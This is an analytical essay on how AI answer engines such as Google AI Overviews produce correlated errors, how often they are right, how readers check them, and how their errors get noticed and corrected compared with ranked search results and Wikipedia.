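*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) had already pointed to this stage of training. The researchers asked models from 2023 and early 2024 to review 742 books and compared the results with readers' reviews on Goodreads. Readers' average verdicts ranged from very negative to very positive, but Llama 2's chat version was positive about nearly every book. Making its output more random or telling it to write as a particular person did not fix this. On programming problems, the models used a narrower range of methods than human programmers did, but their solutions were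 more often correct and efficient.

Both studies are about variety within one model, so they explain why users of the same engine get similar answers better than why different companies' answers are alike. Begin and colleagues did compare four small model families from different developers, and found an average error correlation of 0.40 between families, compared with 0.68 between runs of the same model.

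From those two numbers, we can roughly estimate what competition between answer engines could achieve. Suppose everyone believes the answer they get, and errors have a correlation of 0.68 for two readers of the same engine and 0.40 for readers of different engines. At Google's present share of searches, about 83% of reader pairs use the same engine. The average correlation is then about 0.63, so any large number of readers is equivalent to about 1.6 independent judgments.

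If four engines had equal shares instead, their readers would count as about 2.1 independent readers. If the four engines also made unrelated errors, the figure would be about 5.9, close to the estimate of five for people who use ranked lists. On these assumptions, breaking up the market adds little independence unless the engines also make different mistakes.

### The range of claims

Agreement on test questions is weak evidence of what models write when a user asks them to explain a subject. To study these explanations, Wright and colleagues gave 27 models the same 155 topics, each phrased in 200 ways taken from real user chats. They split the responses into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Two claims shared a group only if each implied the other, which kept a statement separate from its denial.

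They scored each model's claims with a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of all claims that fall into each group, then

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four claims score 4 if each makes up a quarter of the total. If one makes up 85% and the others 5% each, the score falls to 1.8, because most people would hear only the most common one.

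Every model's answers were less varied than the results of a basic web search on the same topics, and larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Models gave more varied answers when they retrieved documents before writing, so answer engines are probably more varied than chatbots that rely on memory. In three of the four model families, newer versions were more varied than those from 2023.

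The measure counts false claims along with true ones, so low diversity is not a fault in itself. The test prompts also differed from most searches, because they were requests for help with writing, which are longer and more varied.

The trend toward more varied claims makes it hard to guess how alike the models of late 2026 are. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors become more similar as models improve, and current models are far better than the ones they tested. But models' errors on multiple-choice questions could easily become more alike while the claims in their essays become more varied.

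The benefit of retrieval was also larger for topics about the United States than for topics about other countries, and the documents retrieved for US topics were more varied. On topics specific to a country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. A synthesized answer about a small country may therefore give its residents the version of their history that English speakers know.

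## Whether people end up right more often, and what they do when the answer is wrong

Similar answers mislead people in the same way only if the answers are wrong and people believe them. How much synthesized answers add to shared error therefore depends on how often they are wrong and what people do when they are. Researchers have run several tests of accuracy but fewer experiments in which people receive a wrong answer, and some of those experiments used models that are now old.

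### How often AI Overviews are right

The 91% figure for AI Overviews comes from the second of two tests by Oumi, which ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to Ortiz, AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google moved to Gemini 3. The error rate fell by two-fifths in four months.

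The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Each question has one indisputable answer that doesn't change over time, and the writers kept only questions on which GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had made something up. Everyday queries are probably easier for a model. But SimpleQA leaves out breaking news and topics on which good sources disagree, and AI Overviews may do worse on those.

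Google told Ortiz that the test has "serious holes". It objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that the benchmark's questions don't resemble what people search for. Oumi replies that its staff checked a small sample of the grading by hand. Google prefers a corrected version of SimpleQA with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi says Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. Three points would be a third of the reported errors, so the corrections could matter but are unlikely to remove most of the errors.

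The complaint about unrealistic questions is harder to answer. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid" but told Ortiz that outside tests are still essential. Google could settle the matter with accuracy figures for real queries, but the data scientist David Bader notes that it has not published a comprehensive set.

The New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* extrapolated from Oumi's result to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This assumes every search is a hard trivia question that gets an AI Overview. If only half of searches get one, the total is about 26 million, and it is lower still if everyday questions are easier. The total is also little help in measuring shared error, because it doesn't show how many people got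 the same mistake.

### Claims that the cited pages do not support

A correct answer may still be hard to check. In February, only 39% of the AI Overviews that Oumi assessed were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. AI Overviews were correct more often after the change of model, but The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the share of correct answers that people could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that about 54% of answers were both correct and verifiable in October, and about 40% in February.

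Xu and colleagues found much better support. They split the AI Overviews from their trending searches into 98,020 factual claims, about 13 per answer. A language model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims, loosely supported another 4.4%, and did not support the other 11.0%.

| Problem | Share of all claims | Example of a claim |
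|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The company AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (another page gives 2023) |

Oumi counted only 67% of claims as supported, partly because its method was stricter than that of Xu and colleagues. Oumi checked claims against only the passages that Google's links point to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page would fail its test but pass theirs. The two studies' questions also had little in common.

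An unsupported claim may still be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even if no cited page mentions it. Xu and colleagues also did not read posts and videos on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. About 60% of the claims their checker marked as missing or contradicted came from answers that cited at least one such post or video. If those posts and videos supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the numbers had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page. In the category that covers weather, only 48% of claims passed.

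A supported claim can also be false. The source for the AI Overview that reported Jake Paul's victory was a post by a satirical sports account. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 11.0%. The 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts are the most likely to be real errors, and a person who reads only the AI Overview can't spot them. Health answers had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

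### The same questions in both formats

None of these figures shows whether a ranked list would have done better. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* cites a comparison in which language models answered about 80% of yes-or-no health questions correctly, and search engines between 50% and 70%.

The models were right more often in this comparison, but a search engine can fail without misleading anyone. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel et al.), which made the comparison, found that only 10–15% of the responses in search results were wrong. Most of the other failures were pages that didn't answer the question. A model usually picks yes or no, so if it is right 80% of the time, it is wrong up to 20% of the time. On these figures, a synthesized answer leaves more people with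 the right answer and somewhat more with a wrong one, while a ranked list leaves more people with no answer yet. Unlike someone with no answer, someone with a wrong answer usually has no reason to keep looking.

Models have improved a lot since then. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to use questions from a public collection that both search-enabled models in a pair had answered badly. Newer models could answer most of these, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves.

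The accuracy of an answer doesn't settle how often people are right, because they can compare and discard pages from a list or reject a synthesized answer. Yazan and colleagues review three experiments that measured people's own performance. Liang and colleagues (2025) gave people Bing Chat and Bing Search for 24 tasks. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. Si and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims with help from either a chatbot or Wikipedia passages. In all three, people were about as accurate with the language model as without it, and they finished faster or with less effort. Those who used Bing Chat also felt more successful, although they were no more accurate.

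These results weaken the case for synthesized answers, whose defenders calculated that readers would go from being right 80% of the time to 91%. In experiments so far, synthesized answers have mostly saved people time rather than made them more accurate. Current models might improve accuracy, especially on questions that people often get wrong when they search on their own, but that needs to be measured.

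### A planted error

An average can hide large losses on the few questions that the model gets wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured those losses in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* by including a question that their model tended to get wrong. They ran the experiments in spring 2023 with models that couldn't search the web and gave no links, so the models' mistakes are dated, but how people reacted to them is still of interest.

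In the first experiment, 90 American crowdworkers imagined that they ran a delivery service. They made five choices between two SUVs, each time looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine based on Bing, and the other used a tool that replied using GPT-3.5. The last choice was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to report that car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the space with them folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

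| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the 4Runner choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the first four choices could easily be due to chance. On the last one, 27 of the 51 people with the language model received the wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car without asking again. The other 24 received accurate information and chose correctly. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so those who received the error seem not to have noticed it.

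The tool always gave the same reply to the same words, so whether people received the error depended on how they phrased their queries. Most of the people whose single query produced the wrong answer had pasted in the researchers' wording. Those who rewrote the question in their own words mostly did better, and the 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies. Nearly half the group avoided the error because of differences in phrasing, but a majority still ended up wrong, and in the same direction, compared with 7% of the people who used the search engine.

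If we take the averages at face value, people using the language model gained three points on an ordinary choice and lost 46 on the 4Runner, so they would do worse overall if more than about 6% of choices were like the 4Runner. Since the three-point gain may not be real, the break-even point could be lower, perhaps zero.

The second experiment tested a warning. 120 people made three choices with a tool based on the older GPT-3, and again the model was prone to error on the last one. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw those numbers in red and the rest in green. On the last choice, 26% of the plain-text group were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. These percentages are imprecise because each group had only about 40 people, but the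 warning roughly doubled the share who were right, from a minority to a majority.

Most of the improvement came from people asking again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in a single query. They were all right on the second choice and all wrong on the third, and only two followed up. In the groups with colours, 31 people began the third choice with a single query for the whole comparison, and 15 of them sent a useful follow-up. On the second choice, where the model was reliable, 5 of 24 did. The experiment made following up unusually rewarding, though, because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for every query except the first on the third choice. In real life, the second reply may repeat the error.

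Words can have the same effect as colours. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap's team in which people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. When the opening sounded certain, nearly 90% trusted it, and when it sounded doubtful, about 90% chose to look up the answer. People do respond to signs of doubt, but a wrong answer that is worded confidently doesn't contain any.

### People who always check and people who never do

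Each person in Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment had only one tool, whereas anyone who sees an AI Overview has a ranked list below it. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people both a chatbot's answers and access to search results. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was based on GPT-4.1 and could search the web. Each person received three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned at random. Participants could click a button to open ordinary Google results without an AI summary, or use any other site, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

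Many people did the same thing on all six questions, with 82 opening at least one page that wasn't an AI tool every time and 63 never opening one. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their general trust in chatbots predicted their behaviour better than anything about the answer itself.

More surprisingly, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, whereas the odds of a right answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. The researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer they found in search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many sources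 credit the elephants. Someone who doubts the chatbot's answer and searches the web may well find the same wrong answer there. A ranked list is a poor check on a synthesized answer when the error came from the web.

Other studies that Yazan and colleagues review also give little reason to think that searching will fix the problem. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. In a study of medical questions by S. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), searching the web made people with an AI system more accurate, but they still did worse than people without one.

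Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. People who were already better at the task may have been more likely to use the tools.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner, giving about half the participants a neutral chatbot and the others a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical models give rough probabilities that a typical participant would end up with the chatbot's answer.

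| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 75% | 35% |
| Warm chatbot | 85% | 53% |

So people were much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, a more encouraging result than the one with the 4Runner. Warmth made them more likely to go along with a wrong answer but had no clear effect on how many questions they got right. Not everyone who agreed with a wrong answer was deferring to the chatbot, since some would have picked the popular mistake anyway. People who rejected a wrong answer could still choose another, because the remaining options included two other common mistakes.

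The experiment may also overstate how much people check. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install tracking software. Those who stayed knew they were taking a test and had a search button in front of them.

### What clicks can show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the everyday browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with no assigned tasks. They made 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

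These figures don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less, because summaries appear more often on some kinds of searches than on others. They came up for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Suppose that summaries had no effect, and that people clicked on a result in 20% of short searches and 5% of long ones. If long searches made up four-fifths of those with a summary and a third of those without, the click rates would be 8% and 15%, the same rates Pew Research Center found. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google made a similar complaint, calling the set of queries "skewed".

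Pew also could not see what had been on people's screens. It repeated their searches in April and assumed that searches that produced a summary then had also produced one in March. This must have put some searches in the wrong group, but such errors usually make the difference between groups look smaller than it is.

A randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids both problems. Xu and colleagues cite its finding that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Pew's raw figures amount to a 47% drop in clicks, so most of the difference Pew saw may well be real. Agarwal and Sen also found no improvement in people's satisfaction, which is hard to reconcile with Google's claim that people are happier with AI in search.

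Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean fewer comparisons between sources. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, which fits the view that users of ranked lists did little comparing. Some of the lost clicks would have led to a single page that the person read and believed. The 1% figure matters more because it shows that almost nobody uses the links that let people check a summary.

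### Whether people's advice becomes more alike

Accuracy and clicks don't show whether the range of views in a population is narrowing. The most direct evidence on that comes from *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), in which the marketing scholars Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Most participants learned about a practical subject and then wrote advice on it.

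*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned about it through either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice to the friend. Those who had used ChatGPT spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice and felt that it was less their own. Across the experiments, people who had learned from web links wrote longer advice, and their texts differed more from one another.

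In the second experiment, 1,979 people could each type only one query, and the researchers then showed everyone the same information, laid out either as a set of linked websites or as a summary. The summary still led to shallower knowledge, which makes it less likely that the earlier result arose only because everyone with a language model had read much the same text. People given links have to decide which ones to open and what to take from each, and they will decide differently.

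A third experiment compared Google's ordinary search results with its AI Overviews on how to live more healthily. The pattern was the same, so it isn't specific to ChatGPT. Adding live web links to the summaries didn't remove it.

Some of the similarity may be due to length. Two short notes that mention only sun and water will resemble each other more than two long ones that also cover soil, slugs and when to plant beans. The similarity is still real, because a friend who gets the short note hears about fewer things to try. But if length explains part of it, people may have left out details more than they changed their minds. The experiments also dealt with advice that has no single right answer, so they are evidence of lost diversity, not of shared error. Hedrih also points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of what they wrote.

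Advice based on language models may also be less likely to spread. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the subject. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. If that holds more widely, people may be less likely to pass on errors from a synthesized answer, and those errors may mislead mainly those who read the answer themselves. Spiro looked for models' errors in the forecasts of a whole community and could not detect any separate influence.

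### How many people adopt a wrong answer

Among people given a wrong answer, the share who end up with it ranges from about a third, with the neutral chatbot, to everyone, with the 4Runner. Neither figure fits AI Overviews very well, because the tool in the car experiment had no links to check, while participants with the neutral chatbot had unusual encouragement to check. Since people hardly ever click on the links in an AI summary, the figure for AI Overviews is probably above a third on questions where people have no opinion already. It should be much lower when the answer is absurd or when they know the subject.

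Not everyone will see the wrong answer, because answers vary with the wording of the query and from one search to the next. The share of the population that an error misleads is the share who see it multiplied by the share of those who believe it.

| Share who receive the wrong version | 35% of them adopt it | 53% adopt it | All adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53%, as with the 4Runner | 19% | 28% | 53% |
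| 75% | 26% | 40% | 75% |
| 100% | 35% | 53% | 100% |

If everyone else is right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong once the error misleads more than 37.5% of the population. Five of the nine combinations exceed that threshold, and more would do so on harder questions. Varied answers and sceptical readers can each prevent a wrong majority, but they work best together.

People's errors remain substantially correlated even when many of them reject an answer engine's wrong answers. Suppose the engine gives everyone the same wrong answer on 9% of questions, a random 35% of people adopt it each time, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The average person is then wrong on about 3% of questions, and the error correlation is 0.33, so even a very large population is equivalent to only about three independent judgments. If 53% adopt the error, the correlation is 0.51 and the population is equivalent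 to about two. Mistakes that people make on their own would lower the correlation and raise the equivalent number of independent judgments.

Better models might make people less sceptical. The business professor Olivier Toubia told Ortiz that many people know AI Overviews are wrong about a tenth of the time but still assume the answer to their own query is right. That assumption becomes more reasonable as errors get rarer, and people who never catch a mistake have little reason to keep checking. If an engine were wrong on 1% of questions and everyone always believed it, the average person would be wrong a third as often as in the example with 35% adoption. But the correlation between people's errors would rise from 0.33 to 1, and nobody who relied on the engine would know when its answer was wrong.

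## How a wrong answer is noticed and corrected

Shared mistakes do less harm if people find them quickly. Correction takes four steps. Someone has to come across evidence against the false claim, recognize that the claim is wrong, and report it to someone who can change the answer. Then the people already misled have to learn of the change. Ranked lists and synthesized answers tend to fail at different steps.

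### The four steps in each format

A ranked list may show contrary evidence beside the error. The neuroscience writer Neuroskeptic once invented a disease, "Kyloren's syndrome", as satire. The Decoder reports that Google's AI search presented it as a real condition, while an ordinary Google search returned a paper that was clearly a fake. But lists can also reinforce an error. When researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre simulated searches by people inclined to conspiracy theories, the ranked results included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting those theories. Asking a second answer engine may not reveal the error. A BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews all soon repeated them, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

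Absurd errors are easy to notice. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) describes how an AI Overview stated in January 2026 that 2026 was next year, and a user on X posted a screenshot. A wrong range for a blood test is harder to notice because it looks like a right one. A warning might make readers more careful, but the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny that its health disclaimers are missing when people first see the advice. In several known cases, the person who noticed the error already knew the truth, as Neuroskeptic did. People who search because they don't know the answer are less able to notice when it is wrong.

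Whoever runs a page in a ranked list can usually correct a false claim on it, but correcting a synthesized answer falls to the engine's operator, who first has to confirm that the error exists. That can be hard when the text keeps changing. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, reports false claims in AI Overviews about images and says Google could reproduce only some of the errors. Some complaints are also false. In 2024, Google said that many of the sillier AI Overviews in circulation were faked screenshots.

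Neither format does much to help people who have already been misled. A website can add a correction notice, but only people who return to the page will see it. Someone who repeats a search may get a corrected AI Overview with nothing to show that the earlier one was wrong. In principle, Google could do better than most websites, because it keeps a search history for many signed-in users and could notify those who asked the question.

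### How many people see an error before anyone reports it

A widely seen error should attract complaints sooner, which seems to favor the shared answer. A simple model shows how far this goes. Let m be the chance that a reader meets contrary evidence, r the chance that such a reader recognizes the error, and s the chance that someone who recognizes it reports it. On average, the number of readers who see the error up to the first report is

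1 / (m × r × s).

Suppose 2% of readers meet contrary evidence, half of those recognize the error, and 1% of those report it. The first report then comes after an average of 10,000 readers. If the question is more popular, the report comes sooner, but after the same average number of readers. If the operator then takes nine days to correct the answer, the totals look like this.

| Searches per day | Average wait for the first report | Readers in that time | Further readers during the repair |
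|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 years | 10,000 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 million | 14 minutes | 10,000 | 9 million |

Nearly all readers who see a wrong answer to a popular question see it after the first report, so the operator's speed in responding matters most. Whether anyone notices the error matters more when the question is obscure. If a ranked list raised the share of readers who meet contrary evidence from 2% to 10%, the first report would come after 2,000 readers instead of 10,000.

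These percentages are invented, and the model leaves out journalists and fact-checkers who look for errors. It also assumes that one report is enough to get an error corrected, but an operator may ignore the first hundred reports.

### One repair for every later reader

The best argument for central correction is that false claims on the open web are hard to remove. On April Fools' Day 2020, the Welsh journalist Ben Black wrote that the town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. TechSpot reports that he marked the story as a joke a day later, but a larger publication had copied it as news and refused to take it down. Five years later, an AI Overview presented the record as fact. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reports that Black told the BBC he was "shocked" and "worried" to find it there.

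Removing such a claim at its source requires persuading every site that copied it to correct it. If ten sites have the claim and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to fix it, the chance that all ten agree is 11%. Google can stop its AI Overviews from repeating the claim without persuading any of those sites.

An operator can also repair a whole class of errors at once. After AI Overviews gave embarrassing answers in May 2024, Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire, according to MSPoweruser's *Google said some of those silly AI Overview results are fake*. Google has also done this with ranked results, adjusting its ranking system in 2007 to stop "Googlebombs", in which pranksters manipulated the results for a phrase (Fortune, 2024).

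Google has fixed some wrong AI Overviews within days. In 2024, one drew on a satirical story about Mount Rainier for "a few days" before Google fixed it, the satirist told GeekWire. On August 21, 2025, another falsely stated that Eminem had performed at the funeral of Jeff Bezos's mother. Google said it fixed the result that weekend, two or three days later, according to Particle.news' *Google Corrects AI Overview That Falsely Claimed Eminem Performed*. But these errors made the news, which probably sped up the fixes, and publicity doesn't always lead to a quick fix. Futurism asked Google about a different error, which was still there when the article went to press.

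Broader fixes have also been incomplete. In June 2026, two years after Google limited satire in AI Overviews, WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) described at least 20 cases in which AI Overviews presented material from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project, as fact. Later checks did not reproduce one of these cases. Google may have fixed it, or the system may have generated a different answer that day.

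### Nothing to compare it with

Critics of central correction argue that a shared error is hard to notice. If everyone has read the same claim, a reader who asks a friend hears it confirmed, and few readers open the links. Variation between AI Overviews helps a little, because two people who get opposite answers may discover that one answer is wrong if they compare them.

Tracing an error is also harder. Pattison and colleagues describe an AI Overview with flawed information about a public park's rules. They argue that there is no ready way to correct the record, because the error may have a "complicated, opaque origin" even when the answer links to its sources. Suppose the AI Overview says dogs may run loose and the park's website says they may not. The staff can't fix the problem by editing their page, which is already right. The model may have used an old leaflet or a page about another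 park with a similar name, or combined two correct sources badly. In a ranked list, the staff could at least see which page was wrong and write to its owner.

When an error does come from the web, it can be unclear who should fix it. A Google advertisement showed Gemini writing that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. A blogger named Hake pointed out on X that this was false. According to Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, a Google executive replied that it was not technically a hallucination because several websites repeat the figure. Google similarly told Full Fact that posts found by its visual search were to blame for the errors about images. These explanations may be accurate, but they don't help readers who saw the claims in Google's answers.

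A correction may not last. The Italian fact-checker Toniolo (2026) warns in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell’IA per le ricerche su Google* that AI Overviews lend credibility to conspiracy theories debunked years ago. Errors can also return through newly published text.

### The boxing match

Grossman and colleagues found the false report of Jake Paul's victory by accident while collecting AI Overviews for trending searches on December 19, 2025. It appeared in the AI Overview for the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", and the fight was due to take place that night. Joshua won by knockout in the sixth round, according to RNZ's *Boxing live updates* (2025).

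The researchers noticed the error because they were auditing the system. An ordinary reader who knew the fight hadn't started could have caught it, but someone who asks who won probably thinks the fight is over. A month earlier, a martial-arts fan who got a Google notification with a premature result thought they had missed the fights. Other fans replied that the same thing had happened to them before earlier bouts, EssentiallySports reports. It isn't clear that an AI Overview was involved, but the exchange shows how people can catch a shared error by talking to each other when the truth is easy to check.

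Grossman and colleagues do not report when the answer was corrected, and they did not test other wordings of the query. Only one of the cited sources contained the false claim, and small edits to a query often change the sources, so a reworded search might have avoided the error. News outlets widely reported the real result within hours, which would have made the right answer easier to find whether or not Google intervened.

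Google's limits on AI Overviews for breaking news should prevent some errors of this kind. Grossman and colleagues got AI Overviews for 4.8% of queries that had begun trending in the previous five days and 12.7% of those that had been trending longer.

### Liver tests and cancer diets

Experts were the first to notice the health errors in Google's AI Overviews that the Guardian reported on January 2, 2026. The newspaper investigated after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. One AI Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what doctors should recommend. Others gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with worrying results might have thought they were healthy.

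On Sunday, January 11, the Guardian reported that Google had removed AI Overviews for two queries, one about normal liver blood test results and one about liver function tests. The overviews were still absent on Tuesday, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The removal took at most nine days from publication. That doesn't include how long the answers had already been misleading people, which probably matters more.

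IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the same queries could still bring up AI Overviews. This weakens the claim that one repair reaches every later reader, because here it reached only those who typed particular words. Google also removed the answer without fully correcting it, leaving people with the ranked list. That may have been the safest quick response, but it didn't tell anyone what was wrong with the old ranges.

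Google said that it does not comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). That policy makes sense if the aim is to improve future searches, but an announcement would have been more useful to someone who had already compared their blood test with the wrong range. News coverage was the closest thing to an announcement. When Futurism asked Google whether to trust AI Overviews for health advice, the reply cited the Guardian's investigation, but a person has to be suspicious already to ask that.

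### The German ruling

In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, which gave people harmed by them a stronger way to demand a correction (Bonk, 2026, *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers*; L'Indipendente, 2026, *Google è stato riconosciuto responsabile degli errori di AI Overview*).

This case reached a court because someone noticed the false statements and had enough at stake to sue. The date of the ruling doesn't show how long the correction took, because an operator can change an answer long before a judge decides, and variants of the false answer can keep appearing long afterwards.

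Liability mainly affects the third step, by making it costly to ignore a complaint. It should work best for errors about a particular person or company, because the subject will notice the error and have a reason to sue. It is less likely to help with an incomplete range for a liver test, which may harm many people slightly without any of them finding out. It could also lead Google to withhold more AI Overviews instead of checking them more carefully, which would send more readers back to the ranked list.

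### How quickly Wikipedia is corrected

Wikipedia is also a single text that millions of people share, but anyone can edit it. Republic World's *Anthony Joshua’s Wikipedia page edited* reports that in 2021 someone changed Joshua's page to show that Tyson Fury had knocked him out in the seventh round at Wembley. That fight hadn't happened either, but any reader who knew this could have fixed the page in a minute, without persuading Wikipedia's operator.

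Wikipedia also keeps a public record of every edit, so researchers can time the repairs. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) found that editors undid half of all mass deletions within about three minutes. The average repair time was more than seven days, because a few deletions went unnoticed for a long time. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) estimated that editors repaired 42% of damage before anyone had viewed it.

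On Wikipedia, a plausible lie is much harder to spot than the deletion of most of a page. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how quickly such lies are corrected by inserting small falsehoods into articles about dead philosophers (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, 2008). Editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. In one of Wikipedia's worst cases, a 2005 biography falsely linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for more than four months.

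Comparing Magnus's result with the times for AI Overviews is unfair to Wikipedia. Two or three days for the Bezos funeral and at most nine for the liver tests don't look especially slow beside his result, but those times come from errors that somebody had already noticed and publicized, so we can't tell from them how long a typical error lasts. Magnus timed his errors from the moment he inserted them and included those that nobody found. AI Overviews have no public edit history, so outsiders can only get a comparable figure by running the same searches repeatedly.

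### A study of correction times

Such a study could start with questions about recent news, since the researchers would know when each fact became public. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) already tests chatbots on dated questions of this kind. A study of correction should leave out questions on which reputable sources disagree, or it will count those disagreements as uncorrected errors. For example, when the paper asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show, Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million and also mentioned a figure of 128.2 million, while the answer key, based on a BBC article, had 125 million.

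The researchers would ask each engine several thousand questions, each in perhaps ten wordings, and follow every wrong answer for some months. One search a day would not be enough, because two identical searches seconds apart can produce one right answer and one wrong one, as The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) points out. An engine that is still wrong a tenth of the time would pass a single check 90% of the time, but 30 independent checks in a row only about 4% of the time.

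For each error, the study would record when it stopped appearing for the original wording of the question, when it stopped for other wordings, and whether the engine then gave a correct answer or none. It would also record how many of the top ten links contained the same false claim, and for how long. It would include errors that remained at the end of the study, so that the results didn't cover only those that were fixed.

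To test whether complaints help get errors corrected, the researchers could report a random half of the errors through the engine's feedback form and leave the rest unreported, except for dangerous ones, which they would report immediately. For the fourth step, volunteers who had shared their search histories could answer the same questions a month later, to show how many still believed an answer that the engine had since changed.

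## What happens when answers feed back into the sources they draw on

People can catch an answer engine's mistake only if there is evidence outside it, such as a park's own website or a report of who won a fight. Answer engines may weaken that evidence, because people may publish an engine's answers and the engine may then draw on those pages as if they were independent sources. People may also stop asking and answering questions in public, which leaves the engine less to draw on.

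### People repeat the answer and the engine learns from them

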